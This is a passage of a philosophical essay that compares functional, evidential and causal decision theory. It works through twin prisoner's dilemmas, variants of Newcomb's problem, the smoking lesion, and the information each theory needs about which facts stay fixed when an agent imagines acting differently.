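In practice, an FDT agent would rarely be certain that there is no link. With the dollar payoffs, she cooperates if she thinks there is even a 0.2% chance of one, so she and an EDT agent would usually make the same choice. They can more easily differ with the prison sentences. Suppose that 40% of pairs match because they are linked, 40% match because of a shared gene, and the remaining 20% match half the time. The overall match rate is 90%, which is above 5/7, so an EDT agent stays silent. An FDT agent counts only the 40% that are linked. If unlinked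 players are silent half the time, she expects 3.7 years in prison if she stays silent and 3.5 if she confesses, so she confesses.

Two players' acts can match without being linked, and it is easy to miss the difference. For example, the forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* considers two highly rational players who each know that one can't cooperate while the other defects. It concludes that they are choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and so should cooperate. But players can know that their acts will match because they know that both will defect. This doesn't settle whether one would have cooperated if the other had.

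Schwarz observes that if a predictor is very reliable, it is natural in English to say that the box would have been full if the agent had taken only that box. With a less reliable predictor, it is more natural to say that the agent would have got whatever was already in the box. This may explain the slip, because a high match rate makes it easier to talk as though there were a link, whatever produces the match.

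Two agents' decisions can also be linked without their actions matching. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* points out that two agents with the same algorithm may both decide to flip a coin and then act differently. In a record of such pairs, the actions would match 50% of the time, although the same function produced both decisions to flip. An FDT agent who knew this would still cooperate outright. If she and her twin both flip coins, she gets $500,500 on average, but if the shared function outputs "cooperate", she gets $1,000,000.

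### Two agents who approximate the same theory

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that even two followers of FDT will usually lack a link. Real agents don't have the time or memory to apply the theory exactly, so they take shortcuts, such as sampling a few possible outcomes instead of considering all of them. Different agents will take different shortcuts:

```
Ideal theory → Agent's approximation → Agent's act
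Ideal theory → Twin's approximation → Twin's act
```

The post treats each approximation as a complete table that pairs situations with acts. Two tables that differ anywhere are different mathematical objects, so they need separate nodes in the graph. No arrow leads from the agent's approximation to her twin's act, so the twin's act stays fixed when she supposes that her approximation gives a different output. She and her twin therefore both defect. Under the evidential version of FDT that the post favors, her output is evidence about the ideal theory and therefore about her twin's output, so she cooperates if the approximations are similar enough.

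This graph separates the two problems that Lewis treated as one. If a predictor builds a rough model of the agent's own approximation, the model is downstream of that approximation, so there is a good argument for one-boxing, according to the post. A twin might match the agent as often as the predictor is right, but her approximation comes from the ideal theory, not from the agent's approximation. An FDT agent could then take one box against an imperfect predictor and defect against such a twin.

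Of the several ways to restore cooperation that the post considers, the simplest is for the agent to allow for some probability that she and her twin use the same approximation. The post argues that this probability would be too low, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the link. It doesn't estimate the probability or specify the stakes, and both matter. If two agents each picked at random from 500 equally likely approximations, they would pick the same one 0.2% of the time. That is enough to justify cooperating with the dollar payoffs, but far too low with the prison sentences. The objection is convincing for agents designed separately, but less so for two agents built to the same design.

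Both agents might instead follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems such as the prisoner's dilemma and approximate it only in hard ones. According to the post, they would then have to divide simple problems from hard ones in the same way, because otherwise their tables would differ. This requirement seems too strict, since it is hard to see why a shortcut that only one agent takes in chess should break a link between their decisions in the dilemma. The requirement depends on using one node for the whole table, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares give the function's output on each observation its own node in their treatment of the transparent boxes.

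In the post's third proposal, each agent imagines that she follows the ideal theory. Both approximations depend on that theory, so changing its output would change both acts. The post tentatively concludes that this fails too, because each agent would realise that her twin also imagines herself to be ideal, expects an ideal partner, and so cooperates. Each would then defect, hoping to exploit the other.

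A reader replied that the post takes the rules for these graphs too seriously. The reader argued that an agent adds a node for a program's output to get a practical model of what happens when she decides, and that agents with different concerns may use different models. She could then put one node above both approximations if that worked well. This is a reasonable account of how people build models, but it allows two agents in the same situation to draw different graphs and reach different verdicts. It also doesn't explain how to tell which graph works well before the game is over.

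The post concludes that no neutral measure of success could settle which theory is correct, and it recommends the evidential version only to people who want their theory to cooperate with similar opponents. Even then, two evidential agents with very little computing power might overlook the correlation between them and defect.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a similarly strict condition, in which an FDT agent considers changes only in what FDT recommends to agents with exactly her prior probabilities, graph and history of observations. Taken literally, this condition means that an agent who starts out 30% confident of rain has no link to a twin who starts out 31% confident, even if the weather is irrelevant to their choice. An FDT agent would then treat almost everyone she met the way a CDT agent would.

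### Siblings, near-copies and successive versions

Bentham's Bulldog lists cases in which it is hard to say whether the two players are linked. The other player might be the agent's brother or an almost exact copy of her, or the players might be Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, successive versions of a language model. If the agent's algorithm had a different output, would the other player's algorithm have a different output too? Bentham's Bulldog thinks this question has no answer, and concludes that FDT doesn't even give a verdict in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor's simulation is exact.

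Siblings share genes and an upbringing, which makes their acts likely to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an experiment by Segal and Hershberger in which twins playing prisoner's dilemmas were more likely to cooperate than strangers. Nothing suggests that the twins cooperated because they thought of each other as replicas. They may have cared more about each other, in which case their true payoffs were not those of a prisoner's dilemma. As with the Scots' fairy tale, the case for a link is stronger if two sisters work through the same argument than if their parents trained them to share.

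The size of the difference between near-copies is a poor guide to how strongly their decisions are linked. If two programs differ only in a line that sets the colour of the display, they make the decision in the same way, and the link is as strong as between exact copies. But if the line sets the program's link credence, at 0.01 in one and 0.0001 in the other, then with the dollar payoffs the first cooperates and the second defects. Someone who can read both programs can check what the differing line does.

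The difference between two versions of a language model can't be traced to a changed line of code. An experimenter could give both versions thousands of dilemmas and count how often they agree. She would learn more by adding a new argument to a dilemma and checking whether it changes both versions' choices in the same way, which would show whether they respond alike to reasons. But this test would change the input to each function, and an FDT agent needs to know what would happen if the output were different on the same input.

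The link between successive versions of a program can also run in only one direction. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* considers an agent whose approximation is based on another agent's, with some errors added. Suppose version 2 of a program gets its answers from version 1 in this way. Version 1's output then affects version 2's act, which gives version 1 a reason to cooperate. But version 2's act doesn't affect version 1's. If version 2 works out its act afresh, it can hold version 1's act fixed and defect, though it is then no longer copying version 1's answer.

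### A chance of a link or a partial link

An agent who is unsure whether her decision is linked to her brother's can assign the link a probability, and with the dollar payoffs, a probability of 0.2% is enough for her to cooperate. But this doesn't answer Bentham's Bulldog, because there may be no fact about the link for her to be unsure of, as with MacAskill's sequence of predictors.

One response is that links come in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have this in mind when they describe a predictor with an imperfect model as having a weaker connection to the agent, rather than a chance of a perfect one. Suppose the twin stays silent with probability 0.7 if the agent's function outputs "silent" and with probability 0.3 if it outputs "confess". The degree of the link is the difference, 0.4, which measures how much the twin's act varies with the function's output and so differs from the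 match rate.

For a single choice, the two readings give the same result. A 40% chance of a full link, with unlinked twins silent half the time, also gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. On both readings, an agent facing Schwarz's sentences expects 3.7 years in prison if she stays silent and 3.5 if she confesses, so she confesses.

The readings give different expected sentences if she can inspect the twin's program before choosing. If there is a 40% chance of a full link, she will learn whether the link holds. She can then stay silent with a linked twin and serve 1 year, or confess with an unlinked one and serve 2.5 years on average. Her expected sentence falls from 3.5 years to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.9 years. If the link is partial, she will find only the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, which she already knew, so she still expects to serve 3.5 years.

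They also give different results in large groups. Suppose an agent has 100 near-copies, and a project succeeds only if at least 50 of them contribute. Copies that don't follow her decision never contribute. If there is a 40% chance that all of them follow her decision and a 60% chance that none do, the project has a 40% chance of success when she contributes. If instead each copy independently has a 40% chance of following her decision, about 40 contribute on average, and the project has only about a 3% chance of success. An agent told only that her copies were "40% linked" to her could not work out whether contributing was worthwhile.

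## What causal and evidential decision theory leave open

When critics object that functional decision theory (FDT) lacks a way to tell what depends on what, its defenders often reply that its rivals have gaps too. Both rivals do need facts that the usual problem statements omit. An evidential decision theory (EDT) agent needs the probability of each outcome given each act, and a causal decision theory (CDT) agent needs to know what would stay the same if she acted differently.

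### What a 99% record leaves out

Suppose 10,000 people have faced Newcomb's problem, and the predictor was right about 9,900 of them. Many different records fit this description.

| Record | One-boxers predicted correctly | Two-boxers predicted correctly | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half take one box | 4,950 of 5,000 | 4,950 of 5,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
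| Few take one box, and she spots half of them | 50 of 100 | 9,850 of 9,900 | $500,000 | about $6,050 |
| Few take one box, and she always predicts "both" | 0 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 | $0 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent who relies on these figures takes one box in the first two cases and both boxes in the third, where the predictor has no skill. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to Newcomb's problem, which was to imagine such a predictor. Stalnaker thought it obvious that one should take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by predicting that everyone would do so.

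The usual calculation for EDT therefore needs a separate success rate for each act. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) takes the predictor's accuracy to be the probability that she predicted an act given that the agent performs it. Fusco explicitly makes the same assumption. But it is easy to treat an overall success rate as the rate for each act. MacDermott and colleagues describe a predictor who "has been right in 99% of previous cases", then use 99% for one-boxing and for two-boxing separately.

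Knowing that each kind of prediction comes true 99% of the time doesn't settle EDT's verdict either. Suppose 10 million people have played. The predictor expected 100 of them to take one box, and 99 did. She expected everyone else to take both, and 99% did. The other 1%, 99,999 people, took one box and found it empty. One-boxers therefore averaged about $989, while two-boxers averaged just over $1,000, so an EDT agent takes both. The same story fits all these cases, though they are different decision problems (compare the title of Levi's *Newcomb's many problems*, 1975).

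Even with a complete record, the agent must still decide which of the earlier players she resembles. If the predictor is correct for 99% of people in general but only half of those who have studied the problem, an EDT agent who has studied it should take both boxes.

### Knowing one's own motives

An EDT agent must also consider what she knows about herself. Her act is evidence about the prediction, or about a lesion, only if she learns something from it that she didn't already know by introspection. Defenders of EDT use this point to argue that the theory doesn't forbid smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the urge, or "tickle", that the agent notices before she acts.

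Suppose half the population has the lesion. Of those who have it, 90% feel a craving to smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among people with the craving, 80% smoke, and among people without the craving, 10% smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Overall, 81% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 25% of non-smokers. But among people with the craving, 90% have the lesion whether they smoke or not. An agent who notices her craving therefore learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking, so she smokes.

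Schwarz mentions that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend EDT, have argued that medical cases would have to be highly unusual for EDT to go wrong in them. The medical case Yudkowsky and Soares use is unusual in this way because the agent can't tell which desires she has.

The defence also fails if the lesion affects whether people with the craving smoke. Suppose that people with the craving smoke 95% of the time if they have the lesion and 50% if they don't. Then, among people with the craving, 94% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 47% of non-smokers. The agent's choice is again evidence about whether she has the lesion, so she refrains.

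The same issue arises in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two players share an inclination that makes each cooperate either 90% or 10% of the time. The two inclinations are equally common, and given the inclination, chance determines each player's act independently. The two acts then match 82% of the time.

- If the agent doesn't know her inclination, cooperating is evidence that both players have the cooperative one. She expects $820,000 from cooperating and $181,000 from defecting, so she cooperates.
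- If she knows that both are inclined to cooperate, her twin is 90% likely to cooperate whatever she does. She expects $900,000 from cooperating and $901,000 from defecting, so she defects.

The match rate is 82% in both cases, and only her self-knowledge differs. If the shared reasoning determines both acts, however, knowing her motives needn't remove the correlation. She may know all her reasons and still not know what she will decide until she has finished thinking, and then she can infer her twin's decision from her own. The predictor's method matters in the same way. An EDT agent takes both boxes if the predictor measured an inclination that the agent can notice. But if the predictor simulated the agent's deliberation to the end, the agent's final choice is better evidence of the prediction than any earlier feeling.

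If an agent is certain what she will do, the ratio formula for conditional probability gives 0/0 when she conditions on any other act. Schwarz points out that people from Kolmogorov to Hájek have denied that such probabilities must be undefined. An EDT agent who accepts this can still compare her acts, but she has to get these probabilities from something other than the ratio formula.

### Which facts stay fixed

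A CDT agent can ignore almost all of this in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their argument for CDT's verdict uses the causal graph only to show that the act doesn't affect the prediction.

But CDT needs a rule for what to hold fixed when the agent imagines a different act. Someone who uses a "backtracking" conditional reasons from a change in the present to a change in the past, as in "if the lights were off, somebody would have gone home earlier." In the same way, an agent might reason that if she took one box, the predictor would have expected it, and the box would be full. According to Schwarz, the philosopher Terry Horgan pointed out that conditionals in Newcomb's problem can be read this way.

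Under the standard formula for CDT, an agent considers what would happen if she performed each act. An agent who allows backtracking could follow this formula and still take one box. Schwarz observes that if Yudkowsky and Soares were only proposing an unusual reading of the conditional, FDT would be a special case of CDT as several causal theorists define it. So CDT must also forbid backtracking, and Schwarz admits that English allows the backtracking reading when a predictor is highly reliable.

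Game theorists use a similar rule when they define a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing hers while the others keep theirs. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) instead assumes that players predict one another correctly in every possible world, so if one player chose differently, the other would have predicted it. With the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs, holding the other player's strategy fixed leads to mutual defection, while Fourny's assumption leads to mutual cooperation.

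### Acts as interventions

Pearl's "do" operator rules out backtracking by treating the act as if it came from outside the system, like the result of a lottery the predictor couldn't foresee. An EDT agent who believed her choice was like this would agree with the CDT agent, because her choice would then be no evidence about the prediction.

But she would have to be very sure that her choice comes from outside in this sense before she took both boxes. Let u be the probability that it does, and suppose that the prediction matches her choice half the time if so and 99% of the time if not. The overall match rate is then 0.99 − 0.49u. This falls to EDT's threshold of 0.5005 when u is about 99.9%, so she takes one box if u is any lower.

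A CDT agent can accept that her disposition produced both her choice and the prediction, and still think that only the effects of her choice count for or against it. She then disagrees with the EDT agent about what matters in a choice.

A CDT agent with a causal graph still has to decide which variable to intervene on. MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs, in which each ordinary variable, such as an act or a prediction, is paired with a second variable representing the mechanism behind it. The mechanism behind the act is the agent's policy. Intervening on the act leaves the prediction unchanged, but intervening on the policy changes the prediction too, because the predictor based it on the policy. MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by whether they use conditional probability, physical causation or logical causation, and by whether they are updateless.

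| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT is a causal theory that recommends one-boxing. An experimenter could collect the data for it by randomly assigning policies instead of acts. It still recommends defecting against a twin, because changing the policy in one player's computer has no physical effect on the other's. A critic can object that an agent facing two boxes can no longer change what the predictor studied. This is a good reason to intervene on the act instead of the policy, but it depends on a view about what the agent is choosing, because the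 causal graph allows both interventions.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between his proposal and the last theory in the table. That theory reverses the arrow from policy to act, so the agent's choice of act affects her policy, which in turn affects the prediction. Unlike updateless CDT, it lets her take account of what she sees, so she takes both boxes when they are transparent.

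### Two games in one story

Wolpert and Benford trace the disagreement about Newcomb's problem to two different games, whose players they call Fearful and Realist (*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, 2010).

- In Fearful's game, the predictor controls how the prediction depends on the choice, P(prediction | choice), and the player controls only how likely she is to make each choice. If the predictor is perfect, the player does best by taking one box, for $1,000,000.
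- In Realist's game, the predictor controls only how likely each prediction is. The player sets the probabilities of her choices, and they are the same whatever the prediction. She does best by taking both boxes, for an extra $1,000.

Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose Realist takes both boxes three quarters of the time, independently of the prediction. The predictor then can't always be right, although in Fearful's game the predictor can ensure that every prediction is correct. The conflict can also arise with an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is equally accurate for each choice, and better than chance, Realist's choice can be independent of the prediction only if Realist always chooses the same thing.

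If a player could choose between the games, she would compare the sure million in Fearful's game with Realist's $1,000 plus the chance of a full box. Realist's game is better only if that chance is above 99.9%. Within each game, dominance and expected value don't conflict. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant and that resolving the paradox doesn't require the concept of causation.

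The abstract of a later paper by Benford and Wolpert also attributes the conflicting recommendations to different assumptions about the probabilities. *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma* corrects their proof, according to its abstract in ICFO's *New publication in Synthese*, but reaches the similar conclusion that the original problem statement lacks causal information and that adding it removes the apparent dilemma.

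This diagnosis is right about the problem's statement, but it doesn't fully explain the dispute between CDT and EDT. A CDT agent doesn't have to play Realist's game. She can agree that 99% of one-boxers find a full box, because one disposition causes both their choice and the prediction, and still hold the prediction fixed when she imagines choosing differently. Wolpert and Benford's two games contain only a choice and a prediction, so they can't represent this common cause. Adding it gives a single causal graph that CDT and EDT agents can both accept while still choosing differently.

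### Twins that cannot differ

The hardest case for CDT is a twin dilemma between deterministic programs. An engineer makes an exact copy of a program, puts the two on computers light years apart, and gives both the same input, which represents a room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for itself, which gives the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. Neither could make the boards differ, even to win a prize, without a source of randomness outside the programs.

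No signal passes between the two computers, so a CDT agent keeps the $1,000, and so does her copy. She knows that her copy will act as she does, but she can defend her choice by saying that its act doesn't depend causally on hers. But both acts follow from facts that were in place before either program started, so she needs a reason to treat her own act as open and her copy's as fixed.

The natural reason is that one of the acts is hers. FDT's defenders reply that no physical fact makes one copy "her" while both are in the same state. On their view, the agent is the decision procedure that runs in both places, so both acts are hers. A causal theorist can accept that the agent doesn't know which copy she is, but whichever one she is, moving her own arm doesn't cause the other arm to move.

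She still has to explain what she imagines when she considers sending the money. According to Schwarz, CDT agents imagine their decision function outputting the act they are considering, not their body doing one thing while the function outputs another. But the imagined case must also include how that output came about. If a fault in one computer just before the choice caused it, only that program's decision would change, so she should still keep the $1,000. If a change to the original program before the engineer copied it caused it, both decisions would change, so she should send the money. Causal theorists usually imagine the latest and most local change that would produce the act, so they conclude that she should keep the $1,000. The engineer's description of the programs doesn't include this rule.

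Some defenders of FDT try to extend the lesson of exact twins to imperfect predictors by dividing Newcomb's problem into the case where the prediction is right and the case where it is wrong. One-boxing is better by $999,000 in the first case and worse by $1,001,000 in the second. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected advantage of one-boxing is $979,000. The causal theorist can reject this division, as she rejects Nozick's second table, because the agent's choice affects whether the prediction was right.

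### A bet on the laws of nature

Determinism also causes trouble for a CDT agent who has no twin. Fusco discusses a dilemma from Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga, which Elga proves formally in *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Suppose an agent is 95% confident in D, a set of deterministic laws. Let H be the claim that the world began in one of the states from which, according to D, she will go on to raise her hand. She doesn't know whether H is true. Consider two decisions, with illustrative prizes:

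- In the first, she wins $1,000 for raising her hand if D is true, and $1,000 for keeping it down if D is false.
- In the second, she gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down.

It seems obvious that she should raise her hand in the first decision, since she is confident in D. The second is a Newcomb problem, so a causal theorist thinks she should keep her hand down. But she can't hold both the laws and the past fixed.

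Suppose she holds the probability of H fixed at h, whichever act she imagines.

1. If she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is. Her chance of winning the first bet is therefore at most h.
2. If she keeps her hand down, D can be true only if H is false. D is then false with probability at least h, so her chance of winning is at least h.
3. So raising her hand is never the better choice, although she is 95% sure of the laws.

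Suppose instead that her credence in D is 95%. H is then at least 95% likely if she raises her hand and at most 5% likely if she doesn't. In the second decision, raising her hand is worth at least $950,000 and keeping it down is worth at most $51,000, so she raises it and gives up the extra $1,000.

Fusco replies that Elga's proof assumes the agent evaluates both decisions using the same probabilities. On some versions of CDT, thinking about the prizes makes an agent more confident that she will perform one act, and this changes her opinion about what a good predictor predicted.

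Fusco illustrates this with an agent who lives in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the agent to go. If the agent starts out 75% confident that she will stay, her expected payoff is $7.50 for staying and $3.75 for going, so she stays. If she starts out more than 40% confident that she will go, she goes. In a second problem, the predictor put $20 in the agent's bank account if she expected the agent to stay, and there is $5 in Secaucus whatever the prediction. A CDT agent now goes, however confident she was that she would stay. So an agent who starts with the same beliefs in both problems can rationally stay in the first and go in the second.

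The example shows that CDT's verdict can depend on what the agent initially expects to do, which few problem statements specify. The example alone doesn't resolve the bet on the laws, because the three steps above work for any value of h. Fusco also questions whether the agent must evaluate both bets by causal supposition, and prefers a version of CDT that gives the agent more freedom to look ahead while deliberating. An agent who has settled on raising her hand is 95% confident of winning the first bet, while one who has settled on keeping it down is only 5% confident.

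That comparison gives the intuitive answer, but an EDT agent would make it too. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to take one box expects far more money than someone who has decided to take both. A causal theorist who uses such comparisons for the bet therefore needs a reason not to use them in Newcomb's problem. She can point out that two-boxing is better by $1,000 at every stage of deliberation.

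### An agent who may be the simulation

A CDT agent can also have an ordinary causal reason to take one box. Suppose the predictor simulates her, the simulation has the same experiences as she does, and she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose also that she cares about the real person's money either way. Let s be the probability that she is the simulation.

If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to fill box B, which gains the real person $1,000,000. If she is the real person, taking one box costs her $1,000. She takes one box if

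1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s), or s > 1/1,001, which is about 0.001.

If there is one simulation and a CDT agent thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, one-boxing is better by $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. But if she wouldn't care about the real person if she were the simulation, she takes both boxes. Her verdict therefore depends on what the simulation experiences and whose money she values, even though a CDT agent can usually ignore the predictor's method.

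The argument applies to a narrow range of cases. One reader of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* pointed out that a predictor might be accurate without simulating the agent, but added that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person might have to be conscious. A predictor who relies on nationality clearly gives the agent no reason to think she is a simulation. The argument also doesn't help with exact twins. Neither twin's act causes the other's, so not knowing which twin she is gives a CDT agent no reason to cooperate.

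### Comparing the gaps

MacDermott and colleagues distinguish the theories by the information they need. The table adds what can remain open once someone has it.

| Theory | What the agent needs | How someone could find it out | What can remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | The probability of each outcome, given each act and what she knows | By watching similar people choose | Who counts as similar, and how well she knows her motives |
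| CDT | What would follow from a physical intervention on her act | By assigning acts at random | Which change counts as acting differently, and which copy she is |
| FDT | What would follow if her decision function had a different output | No known method | Which other processes would change too |

In comments on the *Critique*, Abram Demski defends FDT by pointing out that CDT also takes its causal structure as given. He accepts that physical causes may seem easier to discover than subjunctive dependence, but doubts that they always are. In his example, a robot plays repeated prisoner's dilemmas against an exact simulation of itself. The two moves always match in the robot's records, so Demski thinks it may more easily conclude that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent.

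This shows that a robot could learn the graph FDT needs, but not that the graph would be correct. A robot would have equally good records if it always acted at the same moment as an unrelated machine because both followed the same timetable. Demski concedes that the usual methods for finding causes might produce the structure FDT needs only by accident.

He also argues that CDT can't avoid mathematical counterfactuals. If the universe is a mathematical structure, then supposing that a physical event went differently means supposing that a mathematical fact were different. One reply is that physicists can describe a system by its state and its laws, then work out what would happen if the state suddenly changed, without supposing that any mathematical fact is different. Schwarz likewise maintains that CDT, as Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms formulate it, doesn't require impossible suppositions to evaluate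 ordinary acts.

The objection to counterpossibles therefore counts more against FDT than against CDT. Demski's comparison is stronger for the choice of what to vary. With exact twins, a causal theorist also has to choose between changing one program and changing the original before anyone copies it, and physics doesn't determine which change represents a decision.

But an engineer could make either change and see what the two programs do. She could not make the same function give a different output on the same input, because altering the code would make it a different function. There is no method for finding out what would happen if the output were different, which MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's epistemic problem. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. Its followers also take one box and cooperate with their twins, and they could get the probabilities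 they need by observation. The two theories seem to disagree only in cases such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined.
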